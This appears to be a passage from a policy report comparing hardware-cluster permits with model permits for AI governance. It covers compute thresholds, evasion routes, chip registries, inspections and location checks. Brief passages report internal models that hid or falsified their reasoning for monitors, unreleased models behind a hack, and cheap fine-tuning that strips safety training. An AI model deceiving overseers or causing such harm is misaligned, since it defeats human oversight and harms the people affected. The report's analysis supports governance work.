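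The drawback of early approval is that a cluster lasts for years, and its owner may use it for models that nobody has yet thought of. An essay in the magazine Asterisk addresses this by adding a later step. A registry would record who owned the chips, and anyone with a large number of them would also have to register each training run beforehand, describing its safety measures and the tests planned for the model. Registering training runs is a software-level rule, so somebody has to look at the model even in a scheme that begins with chips.

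The premise also fails for clusters that already exist. A new law would apply to a large stock of installed chips, which regulators would check only after the chips had been bought and, often, after a model had been trained on them.

### A permit can be withdrawn

A regulator can seize chips or cut their power, but once somebody has copied a model's weights, an order to delete them affects only the people who obey it. The essay in Asterisk lists confiscating chips and stopping a training run as possible penalties. It adds that enforcement would have to take weeks or months, unlike the antitrust case against the Bell telephone company, which took about a decade. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an expiring chip licence much like Van Beek's, except that an authority could make it conditional on an audit of the developer.

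A government can withdraw a software-level permit as well as a hardware permit, so it is a little unfair to compare withdrawing a hardware permit with recalling a model. In June, Anthropic switched off two models for everyone after one letter from the Commerce Department, and no hardware rule was involved. That worked because Anthropic obeyed and still controlled the weights.

If a developer disobeys or has lost control of its weights, withdrawing a hardware permit still limits the scale at which the model can be used, though, like withdrawing a software permit, it doesn't delete any copies. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running a single copy of a frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while a popular service needs thousands. Someone with forbidden weights and no large cluster could run the model for a small group, but couldn't serve millions of people or easily train a successor.

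Limiting how many copies of a model can run would do little to reduce some dangers. If a model can design a new pathogen, one copy is enough, because the design can then spread without the model.

### Five cases

Suppose a country requires permits for training runs above 10^26 FLOP and for holding or releasing the resulting weights. It also requires a hardware permit for clusters of more than 1,000 chips, and cloud companies with that permit must check that their large customers have the right model permits. The two kinds of permit would perform quite differently in five cases.

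| Case | Software-level permits | Hardware permit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer never applies | Miss it until somebody reports it | Catches it if it rents a large cluster, and may catch it if it builds one |
| A licensed developer exceeds its approved run | Catch it if the developer reports honestly | Catches a large overrun on rented chips, probably not a small one |
| A thief runs stolen weights on rented chips | Make it illegal, but don't reveal it | Misses a few copies, may catch thousands |
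| A company uses a powerful model only internally | Training permit catches it, deployment permit may not | Reveals the computing capacity but not the model |
| A developer trains a strong model on little compute | Miss it, unless the rule depends on capability | Misses it, unless the model needs many chips to run |

Hardware permits help most with developers that never apply for a software-level permit, provided they rent their computing power. Heim, Fist and colleagues propose that cloud companies could verify a customer's licence and refuse service to a developer without one. A developer that needs 30,000 H100s for three months has few providers to choose from. It could divide the work among several of them, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as hard to detect unless the providers share information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*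 (2026) points out that each provider must also be able to recognise training that a customer has disguised as something else.

If the developer owns its chips, no cloud company can refuse to host the run. The regulator would have to find the cluster on its own, or rely on the conditions of a permit held by the same company that wants to hide the run. That company also controls all the software on the machines. Hardware permits are therefore weaker for a developer like Google, which designs and runs its own chips, than for one that rents them.

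Suppose a developer has approval for a run of 10^26 FLOP but continues to 3 × 10^26. On H100s running at 40% of their peak, the approved run would take about 70 million chip-hours and the actual run about 210 million. Heim, Fist and colleagues think providers could estimate a customer's total from billing records and basic technical data, most of which they already have. Such an estimate would very likely reveal a run three times the approved size.

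A 20% overrun would be much easier to hide. If the developer improved its software so that the chips ran at 48% of their peak, it would get 20% more computation from the same chip-hours, and its bill wouldn't change. The provider also couldn't tell whether the developer had broken some other condition, for example by training on data that the permit excluded. Checking that would currently require access to the developer's code and data.

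A hardware permit is most useful before model weights are stolen, because it can set security conditions for data centres. A software-level permit could impose similar conditions on the developer. After a theft, the thief might need about thirty chips to run one copy of the model, which is far below the threshold for a customer check. Running a thousand copies would take 30,000 chips, and a cloud company would have to check a customer who wanted that many.

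A regulator could close this gap by extending the checks to every thirty-chip rental, but that would affect many ordinary customers. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. The wider checks also wouldn't stop a government that stole the weights from running them on its own chips. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of controlling inference and found none adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

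Some AI companies already have powerful models that they use only internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports from interviews with more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face hack supports this, since unreleased models were responsible for it.

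Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that using a model internally could be even more dangerous than releasing it if the company took too few precautions, because the model might have easier access to private code and to its own weights. Neither a deployment permit that applies only on public release nor McKernon and colleagues' registry would cover a model used only internally, but a training permit would.

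A hardware permit would be of limited help in identifying a dangerous internal model. The regulator would know that a company had 100,000 chips, and could send an inspector or threaten to withdraw the permit. But a legitimate internal model and a dangerous one can run on the same chips and draw the same power, so somebody would have to test the model to tell which it was.

Both kinds of permit work worst for strong models trained on little compute. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, outperformed humans at its task after fewer than 10^23 operations of training, which a hundred H100s could complete in about a month. Lowering the threshold enough to cover a dangerous model trained on so little compute would also cover many harmless ones. A permit based on capability could cover the dangerous model in principle, but the regulator would again rely on the developer to test the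 model and report the result.

Some of these models take little compute to train but a lot to run. Ansari describes how a developer can make up for less training by having the model produce many answers or reason for longer, so a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. Such a model would stay far below the training threshold, but its operator would need the hardware permit if it took thousands of chips to run. This is probably the best argument for including inference clusters in the rule.

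### Whether hardware permits would be redundant

If every developer applied for its software-level permits and kept to the conditions, a hardware permit would add little except a second check on security. A sceptic could reasonably say that the government should fix the model permits first. Hardware permits would also have drawbacks. Sastry and colleagues quote critics who worry that compute licensing would create barriers to competition, concentrate power and let large companies influence their own regulators.

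Under a software-level permit system, the regulator needs some way to find developers that don't apply, and large clusters are one of the few things it can look for. Rahman therefore recommends that rules on models come with compulsory registration of clusters above a certain speed or memory size. Heim, Fist and colleagues likewise present the duties they propose for cloud companies as a complement to rules for developers.

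How much a second check adds depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the first. Suppose, for illustration, that model permits miss 20% of violations and hardware permits miss 30%. If the failures are independent, only 6% of violations escape both. But if hardware permits miss every violation that model permits miss, 20% escape both and the hardware permits add nothing. The checks are more independent when a developer rents its chips, because the developer and the cloud company are separate businesses. Both would have to break the rules or make a mistake for a violation to escape, whereas a developer that owns its chips can hide the training run and the cluster together.

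Ansari answers this more formally by comparing controls on inference with controls on hardware. Nine of the twenty inference controls have a close hardware equivalent. Licensing each deployment of a model, for instance, corresponds to controlling who gets access to a cloud provider's chips. A regulator could get similar coverage from either one, but only if the activity it worries about happens mostly at the stage it regulates and developers have limited scope to swap training compute for inference compute. When they can swap freely, they can avoid a rule at either stage by shifting compute to the other, so the two rules become "necessary together".

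Ansari's principle is useful for stating when the redundancy objection holds. The objection was a fair description of AI when a model's abilities came mostly from one big training run, but it fits less well now that so much capability comes from inference. However, the principle comes from classifying mechanisms and has not been tested. Ansari assigned all twenty ratings, and a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

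A better version of the objection is that a government could get much of the benefit without a permit. Rahman recommends registering clusters. Heim, Fist and colleagues want cloud companies to keep records and check customers, and the essay in Asterisk proposes a chip registry. A law could require all of these without prior approval, as the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill does for security standards, and back them with heavy fines. That would provide most of what hardware rules add in the first two cases.

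Under a permit system, an official could also turn away an operator with poor security before it held any valuable model weights. A cloud company that ignored its customer checks could lose its whole business instead of paying a fine. These powers seem worth having if one stolen or runaway model could do enormous harm. If the likely harms are smaller, registration looks like the better choice.

### Whether hardware rules could replace limits on models

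Gomes argues for putting rules into hardware so that governments can rely less on restricting open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Many governments and companies outside the United States and China can't afford to train a frontier model, so these models are one of their main routes to advanced AI. Gomes expects that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative would push users towards informal channels and foreign providers that regulators can't see.

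Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that ten specially written examples and less than $0.20 of computing could remove the safety training from a model. This worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI kept on its own servers but let customers adjust. Limits on publishing weights would therefore not stop customers from removing the safety training of hosted models that they can adjust.

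The evidence that users would move elsewhere is weaker. Gomes cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that their staff were using forbidden public AI tools. That shows employees ignoring their employers' rules, but not what developers and governments would do if open weights became illegal.

Gomes also argues from history that export controls on physical equipment have worked reasonably well, whereas the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed because people could copy the code. The comparison fits published weights well. It is weaker for weights that have never left their developer's servers, because nobody can recreate a frontier model from a published description the way a competent programmer could write encryption software from one.

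Gomes proposes three rules for new chips instead of restrictions. The chips would produce a signed record of any training run above a threshold. The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copies. And the chips would have to check in regularly with an authority or lose some of their abilities. These are mostly technical checks rather than permits, and developers could still train and release what they liked.

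The rules work worst for the models that most concern Gomes. People can already run small open-weight models on ordinary computers, which no sensible hardware permit would cover. A twenty-cent adjustment that removes a model's safety training would fall far below any threshold for recording training runs. The copying rule is more promising for large models, but it needs chips that mostly don't exist yet, and older chips that don't support it will stay in use for years.

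Gomes accepts much of this, agreeing that no single layer of control is enough and that licensing and access limits can reduce real risks in some contexts, especially for extreme capabilities. Read that way, the paper supports using hardware rules alongside limits on models. A government might reasonably drop restrictions on a mid-sized open model because it had good control of large clusters, but doing so would be reckless for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a few dozen chips might be enough to run it.

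### What hardware permits cannot judge

Information about chips can't show whether a model is safe. Two developers could train models on identical clusters for three months, using 10^26 FLOP each. One might have removed dangerous biology from the training data and tested the model carefully, while the other did neither, yet their power use and bills could be the same. Compute is a rough guide to a model's likely capabilities, and Sastry and colleagues say it isn't enough to fully assess even those.

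Heim, Fist and colleagues found that a cloud provider currently can't verify that a developer ran a particular safety test unless it can see the developer's code and data, so asking for test results isn't enough. They hope that secure computing methods will eventually let developers prove they ran a test without revealing anything else, though this wouldn't show that the test was any good.

Model permits have a problem here too, because an official deciding on a training or deployment permit would have to make a judgement that the developers' own researchers find difficult. The 2023 essay in Asterisk said that compute governance is "only as good as the standards it enforces" and that methods for evaluating advanced models were at an early stage. The tests have improved since then, but the models have become harder to test. Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models have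 hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

A hardware permit can still help to enforce that judgement. It could require a cloud company to refuse any large training run that lacks a valid model permit. The company would only have to check the permit, which doesn't require understanding the model. But American law currently has no model permit.

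## How large a cluster must be to need a permit

ControlAI's compute licence would start at 10^17 FLOP/s, or about a hundred H100s. President Biden's 2023 order, which asked for reports, not permits, started a thousand times higher, at 10^20 FLOP/s. A permit system would cover a few dozen giant sites if its threshold were near the top of that range, but could cover thousands of ordinary ones if it were near the bottom. The threshold's unit matters too, because two buildings with the same number of chips, or the same electricity supply, can differ a lot in what they can train.

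### Four units and what each gets wrong

A chip count is the easiest limit to check, but it goes out of date fastest. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that Nvidia's newer B300 brought in most of the company's AI revenue, and the H100 less than a tenth. A B300 does roughly 2.5 times as much work per second as an H100, so a limit of 10,000 chips now allows about 2.5 times as much computing as it did in 2022. Nvidia also builds each B300 from two pieces of silicon in one package, so a rule would have to specify whether that counts as one chip or two.

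A limit in FLOP/s avoids this, but an AI chip's speed depends on the length of the numbers it multiplies. An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia advertises double the 8-bit speed by assuming that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, halves the advertised figure to 1.979 × 10^15 and uses that to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

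Legislators have mostly not specified which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, defined a computing cluster as machines with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second", according to the state Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the same two thresholds for the Biden order, and a 2025 bill in the Massachusetts Legislature copies the definition. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers and 50,000 with 8-bit numbers, or about 25,000 using Nvidia's advertised figure. A hardware permit would need to name the number format, or owners and officials could disagree by a factor of four about how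 large a cluster must be to need one.

Outsiders can estimate a data centre's megawatts, but megawatts measure electricity, not computing. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has the computing power of 1,019,000 H100s on 824 MW, while Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has that of 818,000 on 1,037 MW. Abilene therefore has 57% more computing power per megawatt. A fixed power limit would also allow more computing as chips became more efficient. The rule would have to specify which measure of power it used, since cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50% to what the computers draw, and average use is only 60 to 80% of capacity.

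A limit in FLOP applies to a training run, so a buyer ordering chips can't know whether the limit will affect them. Any cluster can reach any total given enough time. To turn a FLOP limit into a limit on hardware, a drafter has to choose the longest run the rule should account for.

### How long a cluster needs

Take 10,000 H100s at 10^15 FLOP/s each, running at 40% of their peak:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

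They would take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and about 290 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

This calculation uses the chip speed for 16-bit numbers. A developer that trained mostly with 8-bit numbers could finish in as little as half the time. The 40% is also a rule of thumb. The cluster would need 39 days to reach 10^25 at 30%, and 23 days at 50%. The answer is therefore accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to choose a threshold but not to prosecute someone slightly over it.

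With 10,000 B300s, the speed rises to 10^19 FLOP/s, so the cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in 12 days and 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. At Abilene's efficiency, its computers would need about 20 MW, or 24 to 30 MW with cooling. The cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 14 MW in total, at the 1.4 kW per chip used earlier.

An owner just below the threshold can also train for longer. If the permit started at 10,000 B300s, an owner with 9,000 could still reach 10^26 FLOP in 129 days, only 13 days more than an owner with 10,000 would need. A hardware threshold limits how fast an unlicensed owner can train a model, but not how much compute the training can use in total. Slowing training still has some value, because a developer that needs two years for a run will probably finish with an outdated model.

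Training rules can also set different thresholds for different kinds of model, which hardware rules can't easily do. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note in *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) that the Biden order had a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP but a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The Treasury's rule on American investment in Chinese AI also has a lower threshold for biology. A hundred H100s could reach 10^23 FLOP in 29 days, and they look the same whether the data are proteins or text. ControlAI's very low threshold makes more sense if the aim is to cover biological models, although a short form for harmless uses would then be essential.

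### How many sites a threshold would catch

The largest data centres now far exceed all these numbers. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents and 1,246 MW. If the whole site ran as one cluster at 40% of its peak, it would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two days.

Epoch's timeline of individual sites allows a rough count. It covers 56 data centres, and the counts below include some projected openings and expansions.

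| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Power for the computers | Sites at or above it, December 2026 | Sites at or above it, April 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25,000 (10,000 B300s) | 116 days | 20–32 MW | 46 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 80–130 MW | 34 | 42 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 800–1,300 MW | 3 | 10 |

A few of these may be wrong because builders run late. In the timeline, a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was due to reach 990,000 H100-equivalents by mid-November, but it isn't among the five largest in Epoch's newer figures. Meta's Prometheus site, one of the three counted at a million, is at only 770,000 in those figures.

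The bigger error is an undercount, since the timeline leaves out most of the world's AI chips. Epoch estimates that at the end of March 2026 its data covered 5.2 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 26%. It has since extended its list to 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that the group generally includes a site only if it will draw about 100 MW when finished, and that smaller sites are harder to find. The count is therefore least reliable for low thresholds.

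The 15 million unlisted H100-equivalents could fill at most 150 more sites of 100,000 or above. The true number must be far lower, because Epoch looks for the biggest sites first and many chips are in small ones. A reasonable guess is that 40 to 80 sites worldwide are above 100,000 today. By the end of 2028 there could be 100 or more, since Epoch's list leaves out planned sites until construction has started. At a threshold of 1,000, there could be up to 15,000 unlisted sites, and at ControlAI's threshold of 100 chips, up to 150,000.

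An agency could inspect 80 sites properly. It would also know most of the applicants already, since about a dozen companies own the 34 sites in the table, and Google owns twelve of them. Three of the 34 are in China, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, so an American permit would not apply to them. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, the agency would have to rely mostly on forms instead of inspections.

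The largest sites are also growing quickly. Epoch finds that the record for a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, though with so few data points the rate could plausibly be between 2.3 and 5.1. Epoch expects a pause until late 2027 and then a jump, with Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana reaching 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have been above the record when Colossus 1 opened, but it is now a fifteenth of the record and would be less than a thirtieth of Hyperion's projected size.

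### The 2024 bill's numbers and who could change them

The lowest threshold in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill was 10^24 FLOP, for medium-concern systems. Systems below it would initially have had no restrictions. High-concern systems would have needed permits. The bill also included a higher tier for extremely high-concern systems, which the new agency would have had a year to define.

thezvi thought that 10^24 was too low. The European line is ten times higher and the American one a hundred times. A thousand H100s could reach 10^24 in 29 days. If a 10^26 run costs about $100 million, an estimate from 2024, a 10^24 run costs about $1 million, which many companies and some universities can afford. In the bill's defence, the line triggered only paperwork and testing, and a permit requirement came later. But monthly tests for a million-dollar model are a real burden on a small developer,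 and the agency would have had to read the results. The objection seems right for a rule that was meant to concentrate on the frontier.

For hardware, the bill defined a "high-performance AI chip" and a "major AI hardware cluster". A rule needs the first term to establish which processors count, so that video-game cards are excluded, and the second to establish how many of them together are a matter for the government. The bill let the head of the agency change both definitions to keep up with developments such as more efficient algorithms.

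Critics of fixed numbers have a good case for such a power. A threshold of 10^26 would no longer single out frontier models if every new model eventually exceeded it, and it would miss dangerous models if better methods let developers build them with less compute. Both can happen at once. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also warned California that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete.

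As the number of large clusters grows, an agency has reason to raise the threshold, because otherwise it will have too many sites to inspect. But it also has reason to lower the threshold, because better algorithms let the same cluster train a more capable model every year. An agency that wants to watch the leading developers should let the threshold rise with the largest clusters. One that is worried about a particular ability, such as designing pathogens, should lower it whenever a smaller cluster becomes enough to produce that ability. A bill should specify which purpose its threshold serves, because otherwise the agency could turn one kind of permit system into the other by updating the threshold.

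Neither the EU's nor California's law on AI models adjusts its threshold automatically. The European Commission can change its threshold of 10^25, and Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that California's Department of Technology must assess the state's definition by 1 January 2027.

### Better algorithms

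*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes training compute as an imperfect proxy for risk that weakens over time as developers need less compute to reach the same ability. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give several recent examples of these efficiency gains, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input, and Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as much text. Such comparisons usually cover one design on selected tests, so they don't give a reliable rate of improvement for the whole field.

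More efficient training methods weaken the thresholds for both models and clusters. If new methods cut the compute needed for some dangerous ability to a third, a run that used to need 10^26 FLOP would need 3.3 × 10^25, and the American laws would no longer cover it. A cluster of 100,000 chips could likewise do what used to take 300,000, without its owner buying anything or having a reason to apply for a permit. Rules for counting computation can't fix this, because the developer has used less of it. The regulator has to lower the threshold or test the models.

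### Fine-tuning and the reuse of models

Other ways to stay under a training threshold depend on what the law counts. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four of them in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. A developer could train a model with just less compute than the threshold, then fine-tune it with enough to bring the total above the threshold. The Biden order didn't specify whether fine-tuning compute counted. SB 1047 counted it only if the original model was above 10^26 operations, so a developer that started with a model at 10^25 could apparently have fine-tuned it for a long time without the added compute being counted.

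Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it is usually cheap and very common. At the end of 2024 the Hugging Face site alone had more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. They looked instead for the smallest amount of extra compute that detectably improves a model. In data from DeepMind's *Chinchilla* study of how models improve with scale, the error score varied by about 1% by chance, so they required a 2% improvement. The study's formula relates the score to compute raised to the power of −0.15, which gives

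0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144,

or 14.4% more compute. They rounded this up and proposed to count fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original training.

The calculation now looks too lenient. It measures general improvement, but Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved some abilities with 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. Reinforcement learning has also become a much larger part of training since they wrote. The laws in California and New York went further than their proposal. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both states count fine-tuning and other modifications towards the threshold of 10^26 operations.

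Fine-tuning is no way around a hardware threshold. An owner of 100,000 chips needs the permit whatever the developer calls the job.

Distillation is more troublesome. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model, and the student gains some of the teacher's ability with less compute. In one set of experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also mention MiniMA, a small model trained with a fiftieth of its teacher's compute. They recommend that regulators assume a saving of up to ten times for reused models, so a distilled model would cross the American threshold if its training used 10^25 FLOP. The results vary so widely that any single factor is somewhat arbitrary, and a student that scores like its teacher on a few tests may be worse at everything else.

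It is unclear whether any American law covers this. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn write that New York's RAISE Act includes models distilled from a covered model and that California's law doesn't. But the Future of Privacy Forum describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's, so later amendments to the RAISE Act may have removed the distillation clause.

Distillation also weakens a hardware threshold. Training the teacher model takes a large cluster, which could require a permit. The student model needs perhaps a tenth as many chips, and its developer may have no connection with the teacher's. If the teacher's weights are public, or its developer is abroad, the permit system may never have applied to the teacher's training.

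Pistillo and Villalobos's third technique, model expansion, works similarly but saves less compute. A developer enlarges a trained model and trains it further instead of starting again, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute. At best, an expanded model could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP after using 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A hardware threshold set with some margin would still cover a developer that wanted to finish such a run quickly.

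### Compute moved from training to inference

Pistillo and Villalobos's fourth technique is to use more inference compute in place of training compute, as described earlier. They estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They present these conversions as rough, and the conversions hold only within limits, since a weak enough model won't find the answer however long it runs.

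The effect on a training threshold is severe, because a 99% saving cuts a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP to 10^24, far below the thresholds in the European and American laws on frontier models. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend taking inference into account, but a developer can't know at the end of training how much compute its customers will later use to run the model.

A hardware threshold works better, provided it covers inference. If each answer takes 100 times more computation, a service that used to run on 1,000 chips needs 100,000. The threshold would not cover a user who wants only one answer and can let thirty chips work on it for a month, because no sensible permit would apply to so few chips.

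### Training spread over many sites

The main weakness of a hardware threshold is that developers could avoid it by splitting a training run between sites. This wouldn't avoid a training threshold, because the total FLOP stays the same wherever the chips are. A developer that wants to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days needs about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak performance.

| Permit threshold in H100s | Unlicensed sites needed at 40% of peak | Sites needed if slow links cut this to 20% |
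| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 58 |
| 100 | 290 | 580 |

With a threshold of 100,000 H100s, the developer could train a model covered by California's law in one unlicensed building. Even a run of 10^27 would only have to be split across three sites. A threshold that high would keep the number of permits manageable for an agency, but it couldn't serve as a backstop for training permits that start at 10^26. A backstop would need a threshold of about 10,000 H100s or lower, and the agency would then have to handle perhaps hundreds of applicants.

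It is uncertain how well developers can train across several sites, but the pressure to do so is growing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips and 9 gigawatts of power. No existing industrial site uses that much power, so the paper suggested that companies might spread training over several locations. Epoch AI still described clusters made of several campuses as uncommon in its 2026 data, though developers have demonstrated them below frontier scale. The campuses in such a cluster would be large and joined by fast links, and the owner would still need a permit for each one.

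Evasion would require the harder task of training across dozens of small sites with ordinary connections. On Rahman's cost estimates, many companies could afford this at 10^25 FLOP, but only a very rich developer could at 10^26, and it would struggle to buy that many chips unnoticed. A rule that counted connected sites together would remove the advantage of splitting up the training only if it covered slow links. The minimum of 100 gigabits per second in the Biden order and SB 1047 would exclude the links that an evader would use.

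## How a regulator would know where the chips are and what they do

To enforce a threshold, a regulator has to know who holds the chips, where they are and what they are computing. Sales records are a fairly reliable way to learn who owns new chips, and inspections and timing signals can confirm roughly where the chips are. Finding out what they are computing is much harder, and some of the best tests so far used only one chip.

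### A chip registry

A chip registry is an official record of who holds which AI chips and where. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an entry might contain the chip's serial number, its buyer and the country or site where it runs. Ansari compares a registry that tracks each chip from manufacture to destruction with how governments account for nuclear material.

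The United States has nothing like this for AI chips. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, found in *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) that officials and exporters had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip after export. The Bureau of Industry and Security has licence applications and export filings, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these show how much a buyer has received over time, not what it has now.

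A regulator could start with the chipmakers' sales records, but these often don't identify the final owner. Nvidia sells some chips directly, some through server builders such as Dell, and some through distributors that supply a scattered network of resellers. So every seller in the chain would have to report the serial number and buyer of each chip it sold. If buyers also had to report their purchases, the regulator could spot sales that only one side disclosed.

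A company that uses its own chips, as Google does with its TPUs, has no sale to report, so the registry could start with factory deliveries for those chips. Chip factories already send the Bureau quarterly reports on some of the companies whose designs they make.

Owners would also have to report chips they scrapped, because otherwise they could explain a missing chip by saying it had been scrapped. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate a cluster of 100,000 would lose 450 a year, and an owner that reported 5,000 would need to explain why. The rate is only a rough guide, since it comes from about five replacements a year. A regulator could ask for proof of destruction from the maker or a recycler.

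Serial numbers on labels are easy to copy, but modern AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key that a chip can use to sign a message and prove its identity. The registry could record the matching public key for each chip, so that an inspector could check the chip as well as its label.

Millions of chips are already in use, and a regulator would have to find them to build a registry. The law could give owners above the permit threshold a few months to declare the serial numbers of their chips, and require makers and resellers to hand over their past sales records. Officials would then compare the declarations with the sales records. If a reseller had bought 10,000 chips and its customers had declared 9,200, the reseller would have to account for the other 800.

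Some old chips would stay unregistered, because resellers go out of business and small buyers fall below the threshold. Barring data centres and repair firms from accepting these chips would make them less useful in large numbers. McKernon and colleagues proposed a similar check for users of registered models. A grace period without penalties would also help, since owners are less likely to declare old chips if they expect a fine. This gap in the register should shrink as old chips wear out or become too slow to matter.

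### Inspections and the power bill

Inspectors compare the registry with the chips in the building. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the owner first sends its inventory and a map of the racks. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips and photograph them.

A random sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 5% of the chips out of a site that should hold 10,000. An inspector who checks 60 at random will find at least one missing with a probability of

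1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95,

or 95%. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same confidence. This works only if the inspector picks the chips. An owner that could choose which 60 to show would need to keep only 60.

Short notice matters because an owner with enough warning can borrow chips or move them back. CNAS describes a smuggler who installed 2,400 chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. A second, unannounced visit might have found the chips missing. Inspectors also need to check that the machines work, since US prosecutors allege that another group of smugglers displayed dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers.

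An agency can also ask the owner to send in particular chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. That is too little time to retrieve them easily from another country. They rate the method as highly effective, but *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, rates it as less robust than timing signals. Both assessments are judgements rather than test results. The method seems less useful for a domestic permit, because an inspector can drive to the site.

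Video tours are cheaper, but the owner could now fake the footage with AI. An auditor can make this harder by giving unpredictable instructions, such as asking staff to open a certain rack or hold up a code.

All these checks start from what the owner has declared. In Iraq in the 1980s, international nuclear inspections focused on particular facilities and failed to reveal a secret weapons programme. A chip regulator would need a way to find undeclared buildings, and electricity use is probably the best clue. One rack of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system, which holds 72 chips, uses 190 to 230 kilowatts, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). A thousand such chips would fill 14 racks and draw about 3 megawatts before cooling. Utilities know which customers use that much, but plenty of factories do too. The racks for 100,000 chips would draw around 300 megawatts before cooling,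 which would be very hard to explain as anything other than a data centre.

Satellite images help a regulator find larger sites, because new buildings, substations and rows of cooling equipment are visible from above. They can't show how many chips are inside or who owns them. They are also much less useful for finding a few racks in an old warehouse, where an owner trying to stay under a threshold might put chips.

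### Timing signals

A chip can't reliably report its position by satellite navigation, because the signals are weak inside data centres and researchers have built equipment to fake them for about $200. IAPS therefore recommends measuring how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Light in fibre-optic cable travels about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most

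10 × 200 = 2,000 km

there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 km of the server. Several servers in different places narrow the area further, because the chip has to lie within range of all of them.

IAPS tried this with real network delays between cities. The one-way delay between Osaka and a data centre in Tokyo was 4.665 milliseconds, which put the data centre within 933 km of Osaka and so ruled out China. For a data centre in Shanghai, the delay was 24.24 milliseconds, which gave a limit of 4,848 km. The true distance is only about 1,360 km, but internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. A delay that long is consistent with a chip in either country, so the owner can't use it to prove that the chip is in Japan.

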